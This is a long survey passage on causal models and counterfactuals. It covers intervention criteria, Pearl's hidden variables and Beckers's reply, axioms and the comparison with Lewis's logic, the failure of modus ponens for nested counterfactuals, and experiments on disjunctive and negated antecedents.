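Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that running an experiment to decide between two conflicting models is less simple than it looks. They work with causal Bayesian networks, which give each variable a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes, but they think the same points apply to structural equations.

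They begin with a dialogue in which Omar has measured two correlated quantities, S and T, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that S causes T. She predicts that if he intervenes to set T to 5, the distribution of S will stay the same. Omar tries something that changes both quantities but doesn't fix T at 5, and Sofia tells him he hasn't carried out the intervention. After his second attempt, T is always 5 but S is always 1, and Sofia says he must have intervened on S as well. After his third, T is always 5 and S has its original distribution, and Sofia announces that she was right.

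Sofia could not have lost, because she accepted an action as the intervention only when the result matched her prediction. The two models of the firing squad could lead to the same kind of dispute. If we hold back the first rifleman and the second doesn't fire either, a defender of Y = C can say that we must have interfered with the second rifleman too. If the second does fire, a defender of Y = X can say the same.

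Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it gives the target variables the right distributions, leaves every other variable's dependence on its direct causes unchanged, and creates no new dependencies. Then every model that fits the observational data also predicts the effects of interventions correctly, so no experiment can refute it.

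This criterion is hard to avoid, because four reasonable requirements lead to it:

1. If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions we are considering.
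4. An action that creates dependencies the model's graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Only the circular criterion can meet all four requirements, at least for actions that make some difference to the variables, so we have to give something up. We could count only actions that cut a variable off completely from its usual causes, but this violates the first requirement. If we have some independent measure of simplicity, we could instead count only the simplest action that sets the variable as required.

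A model can fail if the criterion for judging it isn't circular. In a stylised example, a person's heart disease score is on average twice their LDL cholesterol minus their HDL cholesterol. A model that contains only total cholesterol and fits the observational data predicts that raising the total by one unit raises the score by half a unit. But adding a unit of LDL raises the score by two, and adding a unit of HDL lowers it by one. So "if her cholesterol had been one unit higher, her score would have been higher" has no settled truth value until someone specifies which kind of cholesterol is raised.

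Gallow's account does not solve this problem. We can use it to identify interventions if we already know which equations are correct, but that is what Omar wants to find out. Jørgensen and colleagues say that in practice scientists rely on experimental protocols, background knowledge and convention to decide what counts as an intervention. That works well for drug trials, but there is no agreed protocol for changing whether an applicant is Latina.

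### Do Pearl's hidden variables exist?

A further difficulty with Tom's case is that nobody can observe a student's type. Even with a perfect randomised trial, we could learn only that 70 per cent of students pass with the class and 50 per cent without it. Many different tables fit these figures.

Let s be the percentage of safe students. Then 70 − s per cent are helped, 50 − s per cent are harmed, and s − 20 per cent are hopeless. None of these can be negative, so s is between 20 and 50. Half of all students fail without the class, and the probability that one of them would have passed with it is (70 − s)/50. The trial therefore shows only that the probability for Tom is between 40 per cent (if s is 50) and 100 per cent (if s is 20).

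Pearl holds that one of these tables is true and that we don't know which. We can always turn a probabilistic model into a deterministic one by adding hidden variables like Tom's type, which determine how each variable would respond to every combination of values of its direct causes. The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2000 that these variables may correspond to nothing real. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) traces the dispute to an ambiguity in Pearl's work. Pearl once wrote that the value of such a variable may stand for a person's identity, such as their name, or for their relevant characteristics. If the value is only a name, it doesn't cause anything. If it stands for characteristics, we are assuming that someone who had measured enough about Tom could predict his result without error. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez replied in 2012 that this kind of determinism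 is out of favour in science and philosophy and is an odd foundation for a general theory of causality.

Dawid concluded that counterfactuals are meaningless where no real hidden variable exists, and that we can do causal inference without them. This is plausible for many decisions. A school deciding whether to offer the class needs to know the two pass rates, but not what would have happened to Tom. But a complaint like Nora's is about what would have happened to one person, so we lose something if we give up such counterfactuals.

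### Beckers's reply

Beckers agrees with Dawid that we should not invent hidden variables, but he thinks we can assign probabilities to counterfactuals without them. He considers only models whose variables are realistic, meaning that each represents a real property and that they are separable. Variables are separable if every combination of their values makes sense. He requires separability because Pearl's rule treats every intervention as well defined in every context. For example, a model can't have LDL, HDL and total cholesterol as three separate variables, because nothing could set LDL and HDL to 2 each and the total to 5. It is much less clear whether Nora's ethnicity is separable from her family history.

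Beckers then proves that some realistic probabilistic models have no realistic deterministic extension, even if the world is deterministic at the most basic level. A simple case shows how the proof works. Suppose a dial has three positions, which turn a lamp red, amber and green respectively, and these positions are fundamental, so none of them divides into finer possibilities. A model might record only whether the dial is in the red position. In that model, the lamp is red if the dial is in that position, and otherwise amber or green with certain probabilities.

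To make this model deterministic, we need a hidden variable that determines whether the lamp is amber or green. By separability, each value of this variable must also be possible when the dial is in the red position, where the variable makes no difference to the lamp. But then there would be two really different ways for the dial to be in the red position, and we assumed there was only one. So no such variable exists.

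The proof depends heavily on separability. Without it, the hidden variable could be the exact position of the dial. A critic can also say that we should have chosen a better variable. Beckers answers that this advice is useless unless someone can say, without begging the question, which variables are good ones. He adds that people deliberately leave many concepts vague, such as "civil war" and "inflation", and have never decided how these concepts relate to a microscopic description of the world. This second reply seems stronger, since most counterfactuals people care about involve such concepts.

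Beckers's own method for such models is easy to apply to Tom. Before the exam, the probability of passing was 70 per cent with the class and 50 per cent without it. Tom skipped the class and failed, so we lower his probability of passing without the class to zero. We leave his probability of passing with the class at 70 per cent, because he never attended and so we have learned nothing about it. So if he had attended, he would have passed with a probability of 70 per cent.

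This is the answer Pearl's procedure would give if a student's result with the class were independent of their result without it. The helped students would then make up 35 per cent of all students (0.7 × 0.5), and 35/50 is 70 per cent. Beckers argues that any other table builds in a connection between the two results with no basis in reality. Sainyam Galhotra and Halpern reached an equivalent theory in 2024, and Dawid himself had suggested the same independence assumption in 2000.

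The method also gives the right answer about Morgenbesser's bet. Betting changes none of the causes of the coin's fall, so the coin still lands heads and you win.

The 70 per cent could be the probability that "Tom would have passed" is true, or it could be part of the counterfactual's meaning, namely that Tom would have had a 70 per cent chance of passing. An earlier version of Beckers's theory uses the second reading, and the two versions assign different probabilities to some complex sentences. For "if Tom had attended he would have passed, and if he had attended he would have failed", the earlier version gives 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent, and the new one gives zero. Beckers does not decide between them.

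This assumes that the model is causally complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that would help predict the outcome. Suppose that half the students are well prepared and pass 90 per cent of the time with the class and 80 per cent without it. The other half pass 50 per cent of the time with it and 20 per cent without it. The overall rates are still 70 and 50 per cent. But a student who skips the class and fails has an 80 per cent chance of being badly prepared, so the probability that Tom would have passed with the class is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58 per cent. Beckers admits that complete models are hard to find except for things people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes, so one would be hard to find for an admissions committee.

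## Which inferences are valid when counterfactuals are evaluated in causal models?

An inference is valid if its conclusion is true in every model and context where its premises are true, so people who disagree about which causal model fits an admissions committee can still agree about which inferences are valid. For simple counterfactuals and acyclic models, the valid inferences are those of a restricted version of Stalnaker's theory. The inferences valid in causal models differ from those valid in possible-worlds theories when a model has cycles, or when the consequent of a counterfactual is itself a counterfactual.

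### Three axioms

Galles and Pearl introduced three axioms in 1998. Let A be a list of settings, such as "X = 0 and Y = 1", and let V and W be two different variables not on the list. If the list is empty, "A □→ W = w" means that W is w.

- Effectiveness: (A and V = v) □→ V = v.
- Composition: if A □→ V = v and A □→ W = w, then (A and V = v) □→ W = w.
- Reversibility: if (A and V = v) □→ W = w, and (A and W = w) □→ V = v, then A □→ W = w.

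Effectiveness means that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. Composition means that fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Suppose the captain has signalled. If the first rifleman had not fired, the second would have fired and the prisoner would have died. It follows by composition that if the first had not fired and the second had, the prisoner would have died.

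When the list A is empty, Composition oddly implies that if V is v and W is w, then W would have been w if V had been v. Any two facts in a model therefore form a true counterfactual, even if they are unrelated. Stalnaker's version of the Ramsey test had the same result for beliefs.

Reversibility is less obvious. Suppose that W would be w if V were v, and V would be v if W were w. Then, by the axiom, W is already w. This holds in an acyclic model because at most one of the two variables can affect the other. If V doesn't affect W, setting V to v leaves W unchanged, so W was already w. If W doesn't affect V, setting W to w leaves V unchanged, so V was already v. Setting V to v therefore changes nothing, and W was already w.

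Without the requirement that V and W be different, we could start from the trivial truth that the prisoner would be dead if he were dead, and infer that he is dead. Halpern (2013), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, points out that Galles and Pearl left this requirement out, as he had himself in earlier work.

If we add ordinary propositional logic and the principle that each variable has exactly one value, these axioms let us prove everything that is valid in models whose equations have a unique solution in every context and under every intervention. For acyclic models we need one more axiom, which rules out loops.

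### Do causal models add anything to Lewis's logic?

Galles and Pearl claimed that acyclic causal models put no restrictions on counterfactuals "beyond those imposed by Lewis's framework". Halpern shows that this is false if taken literally, because reversibility is valid in acyclic causal models but not in Lewis's logic. Suppose that the captain didn't signal and neither rifleman fired. Lewis's logic allows an ordering on which a world where both fire is closer to ours than any world where only one does. On that ordering, each rifleman would have fired if the other had, although neither did, which reversibility rules out. Lewis's ranking of miracles would probably exclude this ordering, but that ranking is not part of his logic.

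Pearl told Halpern that he had meant to restrict both frameworks to acyclic models. Nobody had defined an acyclic system of possible worlds, so Halpern wrote a definition. In such a system, each setting of the variables has a single nearest world. The variables also have an order, and setting a later variable never changes the value of an earlier one in the nearest world.

Halpern then proves that every acyclic causal model has a matching system of this kind that makes the same counterfactuals true, and that every such system has a matching acyclic causal model. We get from equations to worlds by letting the nearest A-world be the solution of the submodel for A. To recover the equations from the worlds, we go through the variables in order and read off the value each would have for every combination of values of the earlier ones. So the same counterfactuals are valid in both, provided that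 their antecedents only set variables and their consequents contain no further counterfactuals.

Since there is always a single nearest world, this is Stalnaker's theory rather than Lewis's. So in a deterministic acyclic model of Nora's case with a variable for her ethnicity, either "she would have been admitted" or "she would have been turned down" is true in any given context.

Models with cycles are different, even if their equations always have a unique solution. Halpern's example has three variables, which we can think of as three people deciding whether to go to a party:

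- Ann goes if and only if Cleo goes and Ben doesn't.
- Ben goes if and only if Ann goes and Cleo doesn't.
- Cleo goes if and only if Ben goes and Ann doesn't.

The only solution is that nobody goes. If we make Ann go, Ben goes and Cleo doesn't. If we make Ben go, Cleo goes and Ann doesn't. If we make Cleo go, Ann goes and Ben doesn't.

No ordering of worlds gives these three results. If Ann goes in a nearest world where at least one of them goes, that world is also a nearest world where Ann goes, so Ben goes and Cleo doesn't. But it is then also a nearest world where Ben goes, so Cleo does go, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction follows if we start with Ben or Cleo.

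This argument shows that Galles and Pearl were wrong to ignore one of Lewis's axioms. They ignored it because it concerns antecedents with "or", which their language couldn't express. But a proof can need a sentence with "or" even when its premises and conclusion have none. We reached our conclusion about Ann, Ben and Cleo by considering what would happen if Ann or Ben or Cleo went.

Jiji Zhang has tried to identify exactly which causal models fit Lewis's theory. Halpern reports that Zhang first found two conditions that a causal model meets if and only if it satisfies counterparts of Lewis's axioms. The model must always have a solution, and if some solution of the submodel for A also makes B true, every solution of the submodel for "A and B" must solve the submodel for A. But the party model meets both conditions and has no matching system of worlds, so the conditions don't guarantee one.

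In *A Characterization of Lewisian Causal Models*, Fang and Zhang (2023) supply the missing conditions. One of them concerns loops like the one from Ann to Ben to Cleo and back to Ann. Because each person's going brings the next person along, the condition requires a solution in which Ann's going brings Cleo along, but there isn't one. Fang and Zhang also prove that the models that fit Stalnaker's theory are exactly those with unique solutions and no cycle of counterfactual dependence.

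Halpern says he knows of no interesting real situation that calls for a cyclic model with unique solutions. If he is right, the party example matters mainly to logicians, and we can evaluate simple counterfactuals with either structural equations or possible worlds.

### How modus ponens fails

Modus ponens is the inference from A and "if A, E" to E. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, it corresponds to weak centering, the condition that no world is closer to a given world than that world itself. Strong centering also rules out ties, so each world is the only one closest to itself.

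Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extended the rule for causal models to counterfactuals inside the consequents of other counterfactuals, and showed that modus ponens then fails. Suppose again that the captain has signalled, so C = X = Y = D = 1. Consider "if the first rifleman had fired, then if the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died":

X = 1 □→ (C = 0 □→ D = 1)

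To evaluate it, we replace X = C with X = 1, and then set C to 0 in the resulting submodel.

| | Original model | Submodel with X set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for X | X = C | X = 1 |
| Equation for Y | Y = C | Y = C |
| Equation for D | D = X or Y | D = X or Y |
| If C = 1 | X = Y = D = 1 | X = Y = D = 1 |
| If C = 0 | X = Y = D = 0 | X = 1, Y = 0, D = 1 |

In the submodel, the prisoner dies even without a signal, so the nested counterfactual is true. The first rifleman did fire, so by modus ponens it should follow that the prisoner would have died if the captain had not signalled. But in the original model nobody fires without a signal, so this conclusion is false.

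Modus ponens fails here because the equation X = C is cut. As long as the captain signals, the cut changes no values, so the submodel agrees with the actual situation on every non-conditional fact. For this reason, as Briggs notes, modus ponens remains valid when the consequent is not a conditional. But in the submodel the first rifleman fires with or without a signal, and this matters for the inner counterfactual, which is about what happens without one.

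The problem cannot arise if the outer antecedent is about an exogenous variable, which has no equation to cut. Nora is Latina, so supposing that she is changes nothing in a model where her ethnicity is exogenous. If the model instead made her ethnicity depend on her ancestry, the same supposition would cut that dependence.

Briggs compares the case to one that Vann McGee published in 1985. Before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would.

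### Why something has to go

McGee's case depends on a principle called import–export, according to which "if A, then if B, E" is equivalent to "if A and B, E". The causal-model rule obeys this principle when A and B set different variables, because setting one and then the other gives the same submodel as setting both together. McGee showed that no reasonable conditional can satisfy both import–export and modus ponens without exception. We can see why in three steps:

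1. "If A is false or E is true, and A is true, then E" holds in every case, because its antecedent entails E.
2. By import–export, "if A is false or E is true, then if A, E" also holds in every case.
3. By modus ponens, "if A, E" is true whenever A is false or E is true.

The conditional is now the material conditional, so "if Nora had not been Latina, the moon would have fallen into the sea" is true again.

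In *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds*, Stern (2021) accepts that modus ponens fails for nested counterfactuals, but wants to keep the idea that no world is closer to ours than our own. The first rifleman actually fired, so on the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, supposing that he fired leaves us in the actual world. Supposing next that there was no signal takes us to a world where nobody fires, because the supposition about the rifleman is no longer held fixed.

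Stern revises a theory of McGee's on which we remember it. We keep a set of hypotheses and add each antecedent as we come to it. If a new hypothesis contradicts an old one, we drop the old one. When we reach a consequent that isn't a conditional, we check whether it is true in the nearest worlds where all the remaining hypotheses hold. For the nested sentence, those are worlds where the first rifleman fires without a signal, so the prisoner dies. Weak centering still holds, but it no longer guarantees modus ponens.

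This is a good way to make sense of Briggs's result. Stern also warns that philosophers who find Briggs's verdict wrong may have learned to interpret counterfactuals as Lewis did. But *Non-strict Interventionism* (2022) provides some evidence from outside philosophy, reporting an empirical study whose results support the objection that the causal-model rule, in its usual form, misinterprets nested counterfactuals.

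### Leaving the equations alone

Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, calls a theory strictly interventionistic if evaluating a counterfactual always requires making the variables in its antecedent independent of their usual causes. Most well-known theories based on causal models are strictly interventionistic. Fisher argues against them with a class of counterexamples and replies to Briggs. If we give up strict interventionism, we don't have to cut variables off from their causes when the antecedent is already true, so we don't need the submodel that caused the trouble.

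Vandenburgh, in *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, gives up strict interventionism by changing the values of exogenous variables and leaving all the equations as they were. To let the riflemen fire without a signal, we add an exogenous variable for each:

- X = C or U
- Y = C or T
- D = X or Y

A counterfactual is true if its consequent is true after every minimal change to the exogenous variables that makes its antecedent true. A change is minimal if no part of it would be enough to make the antecedent true.

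When the captain has signalled and U and T are 0, the first rifleman has fired, so the outer antecedent of Briggs's sentence is already true and we change nothing. The prisoner would not have died without a signal, so the nested sentence is false and is not a counterexample to modus ponens. But "if the first rifleman had fired and the captain had not signalled, the prisoner would have died" is true, because we set C to 0 and U to 1 to evaluate it. Vandenburgh's account therefore violates import–export instead.

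The account has more difficulty with the sentence "If the first rifleman had not fired, the prisoner would still have died," which was easy to evaluate earlier. Under the equations above, the first rifleman doesn't fire only if there is no signal. Without the signal, the second rifleman doesn't fire either, so the prisoner lives and the sentence is false on this account.

Vandenburgh responds by using exogenous variables with an "off" value. While such a variable is off, the rifleman follows the signal, but any other value overrides the signal. We can now stop the first rifleman by overriding the signal to him alone. But withdrawing the signal altogether is also a minimal change. The prisoner dies after the first change and lives after the second, so the sentence is still false.

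To make it true, we need a further restriction, which Vandenburgh adapts from Eric Hiddleston. We discard a minimal change if another one keeps more of the variables that the antecedent doesn't affect at their original values. Overriding the first rifleman changes neither the signal nor what the second rifleman does, so we discard the change that withdraws the signal, and the prisoner dies. Vandenburgh's method then comes close to replacing an equation, except that it does nothing when the antecedent is already true, which preserves modus ponens.

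Vandenburgh argues that the extra variables are more than a trick, because realistic models hardly ever list every influence on a variable. Economists, for example, often include a "monetary policy shock", a change in interest rates that doesn't come from the usual economic conditions. But adding an exogenous variable, even one that is almost never active, can then change whether a counterfactual is true. Vandenburgh accepts this, because experts who disagree about a model also disagree about counterfactuals.

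### Which worlds can we compare?

Vandenburgh proves that the basic account, without Hiddleston's restriction, satisfies the axioms of a logic due to John Pollock, which is weaker than Lewis's. Suppose that E would be true if A were, and that B might be true if A were. It follows in Lewis's logic, but not in Pollock's, that E would be true if A and B both were.

Vandenburgh's counterexample has two lamps and three switches, all of them off. The left lamp is on if the left or middle switch is on, and the right lamp is on if the middle or right switch is on. If the right lamp had been on, the left switch would still have been off, because we would have turned on the middle switch or the right one. The left lamp might have been on too, since the middle switch lights both. But it doesn't follow that if both lamps had been on, the left switch would have been off, because turning on the left and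 right switches together is also a minimal way to light both lamps.

Lewis assumes that, for any two worlds, one is closer to ours or they are equally close. Vandenburgh compares two changes only if one includes the other, so turning on the middle switch is neither a smaller nor a larger change than turning on the other two. We could restore Lewis's inference by counting switches, but the number of changes would depend on how many variables we used to describe the situation.

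In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025), Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues also leave some worlds incomparable, but they don't use interventions. They give each world a list of facts and a list of causal laws that the facts must obey. One world is at least as similar to ours as another if it keeps every actual law that the other keeps, and differs from ours only on facts where the other differs too. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the laws that makes the antecedent possible. Weak centering holds, so modus ponens is valid even for nested counterfactuals.

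Their own example illustrates the drawback. Pressing a certain key makes a character in a video game jump, but nobody is pressing it and the character is standing still. The closest worlds where the player presses the key include one where the character jumps and another where the law about the key fails and the character stays still. The first keeps more laws and the second keeps more facts, so neither is closer. We can conclude only that the character might jump if the player pressed the key. To conclude that it would, we have to add to the antecedent that the law still holds. Lewis ranked the respects of similarity to deal with this kind of problem when he discussed Nixon's button, and it is hard to see how to manage without such a ranking.

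Lorini, one of the same researchers, connects interventions with the theory of belief revision in an earlier paper, *A Rule-Based Modal View of Causal Reasoning*. He treats an intervention as replacing one sentence with another in a list of causal laws, an operation that logicians first studied for lists of beliefs. He also states conditions under which the interventionist conditional is a special case of a Lewisian one.

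Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, take a definition of causation that Halpern and Pearl had stated for causal models and restate it for any framework that has counterfactuals. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some other truth C such that, had A been false and C still true, B would have been false. They prove that the two definitions give the same causes in systems of worlds that match acyclic models.

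### Laws that leave room for chance

So far, the equations have determined a single value for each variable given the values of the others. Barbero's *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2026) studies models whose laws may allow a variable several values, without assigning probabilities to them. For example, if I toss a coin, the law allows it to land heads or tails but not to stay in my pocket.

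Halpern counts a counterfactual as true if its consequent holds in every solution of the submodel. If we apply the same standard here, "if I had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads or tails" is true, but "if I had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" and the corresponding sentence about tails are both false. If the committee's decision depends partly on chance, both sentences about Nora could also be false, as they are on Lewis's account when worlds tie for closest.

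Strong centering can also fail when the equations have more than one solution. Fang and Zhang describe a natural class of causal models, wider than those that fit Lewis's theory, whose logic has only weak centering. This might happen, for example, with the looped equations P = Q and Q = P. Add an unrelated variable R, and suppose that all three variables are 1. If we set R to 1, which it already is, the equations still have a solution where P and Q are 0. So "if R had been 1, P would have been 1" is false, although R and P are both 1. Modus ponens remains valid, because the actual state is still among the solutions.

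Barbero also finds that if the description of a model doesn't specify which variables have laws, a language that allows counterfactuals in consequents can define the class of deterministic models, but the usual language of unnested counterfactuals cannot. We could keep modus ponens by refusing to nest counterfactuals, but we would lose a way of stating whether the laws are deterministic.

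## What if the antecedent says "not" or "or"?

The standard rule for causal models covers only antecedents that set particular variables to particular values. Many ordinary antecedents are less definite. Halpern gives the example of a defeated candidate who would have won if he had picked another running mate or spent his money more wisely.

Suppose again that the captain has signalled, and consider "if the first or the second rifleman had not fired, the prisoner would have lived". We could make the antecedent true by stopping the first rifleman, the second, or both. The prisoner lives if we stop both, but dies if we stop only one. The equations don't determine which intervention to use.

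"Not" causes the same problem when a variable has more than two values. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* quotes Einstein's remark that if he were not a physicist, he would probably be a musician. A model with a variable for Einstein's job could set it to barber, electrician or unemployed, and the antecedent doesn't specify which. "If Nora had not been Latina" likewise rules out one value without specifying which other value should replace it.

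### Checking every alternative

Briggs, whose counterexample to modus ponens comes from the same paper, proposes that we try all the interventions that correspond to the antecedent. For "or", the rule is:

(A or B) □→ E is true if and only if A □→ E, B □→ E and (A and B) □→ E are all true.

If the antecedent is "V is not v", we try every intervention that sets V to some other value. Briggs treats "not both A and B" exactly like "not A or not B".

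The sentence about the riflemen is false under this rule, because the prisoner dies if only one of them holds fire. "If the first or the second rifleman had not fired, the prisoner would still have died" is also false, because he lives if neither fires. Briggs mentions, but does not adopt, a variant in which a counterfactual is indeterminate when its consequent is true under some alternatives and false under others.

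Under the rule, "if A or B, E" implies both "if A, E" and "if B, E", an inference called simplification. This often sounds right. In an example from *unspecific antecedents*, someone remarks on a hot summer's day that if it had rained or snowed, the match would have been cancelled. We take this to imply that snow would have stopped the match. But worlds with rain are presumably closer to ours than worlds with snow, so on the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis the remark implies nothing about what would have happened if it had snowed.

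Kit Fine pointed out in 1975 that simplification can lead to false conclusions if we may also swap logically equivalent antecedents. "The match was struck" is equivalent to "the match was struck, or it was struck and wet". So from "if the match had been struck, it would have lit", we can infer "if it had been struck, or struck and wet, it would have lit". By simplification, the match would then have lit if it had been struck and wet. Briggs therefore forbids the swap, arguing that different interventions make the two antecedents true. Halpern and Pass object that Briggs never justifies the rule for "or" itself.

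*Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, by Günther, instead uses three complete cases: A and B, A without B, and B without A. This matters when A would cause B, as in "if the captain had not signalled or the first rifleman had not fired, the first rifleman would not have fired". The sentence sounds true and is true on Briggs's rule, but it is false on Günther's because in one of the three cases the rifleman fires without a signal.

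### Santorio's premises

Santorio (2019), in *Interventions in Premise Semantics*, starts from a different tradition, in which a counterfactual is true if its consequent follows from the antecedent together with a stock of true premises. In *Filtering semantics for counterfactuals* (2014), Santorio had argued against standard versions of that tradition with a love triangle, in which Billy pursues Andy, Charlie pursues Billy and Andy pursues Charlie. The loop resembles Halpern's party, and standard theories license an inference about it that speakers reject. Santorio's remedy is to let the antecedent remove premises, as an intervention removes equations. Zhang (2019), in slides on the theory, sets out how this works:

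1. Pair each premise with the question it answers. The equation X = C becomes the question whether the first rifleman fires, paired with the premise that he fires if and only if the captain signals.
2. Find every minimal combination of answers that entails the antecedent.
3. For each combination, remove the premises that belong to those questions and put the answers in their place.
4. The counterfactual is true if the consequent follows from every set of premises that results.

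The antecedent "the first or the second rifleman had not fired" has two minimal combinations. In one, the first rifleman doesn't fire, and in the other, the second doesn't. Stopping both is not minimal, because stopping either is enough. The prisoner dies in both minimal cases, so "he would still have died" is true on Santorio's theory. It is false on Briggs's.

### The two switches

Ordinary speakers' judgements bear on this disagreement. In *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) tested these judgements with a version of Lifschitz's lamp. A hallway has a switch at each end, and the light is on when the switches are in the same position. Both are now up, so the light is on. Each of 2,299 native speakers of American English judged one of five counterfactuals and a control sentence. The researchers discarded 38 per cent of the responses, mostly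 because people got the control sentence wrong, which left 1,425.

| Antecedent | The light would be | True (%) | False (%) | Indeterminate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A was down | off | 66.0 | 2.3 | 31.6 |
| B was down | off | 65.1 | 3.0 | 31.9 |
| A or B was down | off | 69.3 | 3.9 | 26.8 |
| A and B were not both up | off | 22.0 | 36.6 | 41.4 |
| A and B were not both up | on | 21.5 | 31.5 | 47.0 |

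Since a switch that isn't up is down, "A or B was down" and "A and B were not both up" are logically equivalent. In a pretest with both switches down, most people accepted each as a plain statement (81 and 91 per cent). But they judged counterfactuals with these antecedents very differently. When the researchers changed the wiring so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 85 per cent accepted that it would be off if they were not both up, so the longer sentence was not simply too hard to understand.

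The result counts against any theory on which logically equivalent antecedents are interchangeable. It also seems to count against the idea that we consider only the smallest change that makes the antecedent true. Suppose the light would be off if A were down, and also if B were down. Any nearest world where the switches are not both up is either a nearest world where A is down or a nearest world where B is down. So the light is off in every such world, however we define "nearest", and the fourth sentence has to be true.

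However, nobody judged all three sentences, so the experiment didn't show any individual accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion. If the groups were alike, at least 31 per cent of people would accept both premises, compared with the 22 per cent who accept the conclusion. The true gap is probably much wider, since hardly anyone has a reason to treat the two switches differently.

Briggs's rule treats the two antecedents as exactly equivalent. One of the alternatives it allows for is that both switches are down, which leaves the light on, so both sentences come out false. That is the wrong result for "A or B was down". Santorio's rule allows for only one switch being down at a time, so both sentences come out true, which is wrong for "not both up".

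Ciardelli and colleagues account for both judgements by treating "or" as introducing two separate suppositions. We suppose that A is down while B stays up, then that B is down while A stays up, and the light is off in both cases. "Not both up" is a single supposition that puts the positions of both switches at stake. Facts at stake can vary freely, without any preference for small changes, so we also have to consider the case where both switches are down.

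### Is the problem "not"?

In *The similarity approach strikes back* (2018), Schulz replies that the problem comes from negation, not similarity. She later ran an experiment in which switch A is up, switch B is down and the electricity has failed. Participants judged whether the light would be off if the electricity was working and the switches were not both up. The switches already satisfy their part of the antecedent, so the smallest change is to restore the power, which leaves the light off. But 59 per cent of participants called the sentence false and only 26 per cent called it true. The result is also a problem for Ciardelli and colleagues' account, on which the switches should stay fixed because their positions don't help to make the antecedent false.

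Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg report these figures in *Alternatives in counterfactuals* and repeat the original experiment with a simpler story. The twins Arthur and Bill are both on the left of a see-saw, which balances if they sit on opposite sides. Each of the main experiments had 200 participants. The original difference reappeared, but "if Arthur or Bill were not on the left" got about as little agreement as "if Arthur and Bill were not both on the left". Even "if Arthur was not on the left, the see-saw would be balanced" got less agreement than "if Arthur was on the right", although the two antecedents describe the same position.

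Participants also chose pictures of how things would look if the antecedent were true. When the antecedent contained no "not", 11 per cent included a picture with both boys on the right. About half did so for "Arthur was not on the left", and about three quarters for "not both on the left". Romoli and colleagues conclude that "not" makes people consider extra alternatives, and that we can keep the idea of minimal change.

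This weakens the original argument, because people who doubt the conclusion may also doubt the premises when the premises contain "not". In the see-saw story, about three in ten people answered "true" whether the sentence contained a simple "not" or "not both". Ciardelli and colleagues had tried "not up" in place of "down" and found little change. Between 60 and 75 per cent answered "true", but they had to reject 72 per cent of the responses in that test.

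Later evidence against the similarity approach doesn't depend on "or" or "not". McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, tested the inference from "if A, B", "if B, A" and "if A, E" to "if B, E". Half of their participants gave answers on which the inference fails. But it is also valid in acyclic causal models when A and B only set variables, so the result is no reason to prefer those models to the similarity approach.

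### Weighing the alternatives

Lassiter thinks that requiring every alternative to agree is too strict. Suppose someone at a Rolling Stones concert with 90,000 fans says that if not all of them had come, there would still be a lot of people here. This is surely true. On Ciardelli and colleagues' account, however, every fan's attendance can vary, so we have to consider an empty stadium, and the sentence is not true.

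Simplification has similar counterexamples. "If it were raining or snowing in Washington, it would be raining" seems fine, but it shouldn't follow that if it were snowing, it would be raining. Defenders of simplification answer that the speaker is treating snow as impossible, which makes the conclusion trivially true. Lassiter changes the example to "it's likely, but not certain, that it would be raining", which allows for the possibility of snow.

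His own proposal is to weight the interventions by how likely they are. We first set aside the facts that make the antecedent false and any that depend on them. Call the facts that remain F. The weight of an intervention i is then

W(i) = P(i | F) / (the sum of P(j | F) over all interventions j that make the antecedent true),

where P(i | F) is the probability that things would have turned out as i sets them. The probability of the counterfactual is the total weight of the interventions after which the consequent holds. In Washington, if rain has a probability of 2 per cent and snow 0.1 per cent, it would be raining with a probability of 0.02/0.021, or about 95 per cent.

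Now take "if the riflemen had not both fired, the prisoner would still have died". Suppose the captain had a 1 per cent chance of not signalling and each rifle had a 10 per cent chance of jamming.

- Only the first fires: 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0891.
- Only the second fires: 0.0891 again.
- Neither fires: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0199.

The prisoner dies in the first two cases, so the probability is 0.1782/0.1981, or about 90 per cent. If the captain had an even chance of withholding the signal, the probability would fall to about 15 per cent. (Lassiter gives 28 per cent, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The captain's character matters because we reason backwards from the riflemen to him when choosing between interventions, though not when working out their effects.

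We know nothing about who sets the two switches, so Lassiter gives the three alternatives equal weight. If the switches were not both up, the light would then be off with probability 2/3. He suggests that this intermediate probability may explain why so many people answered "indeterminate". He leaves open whether such sentences are true or false at all, or only more or less probable.

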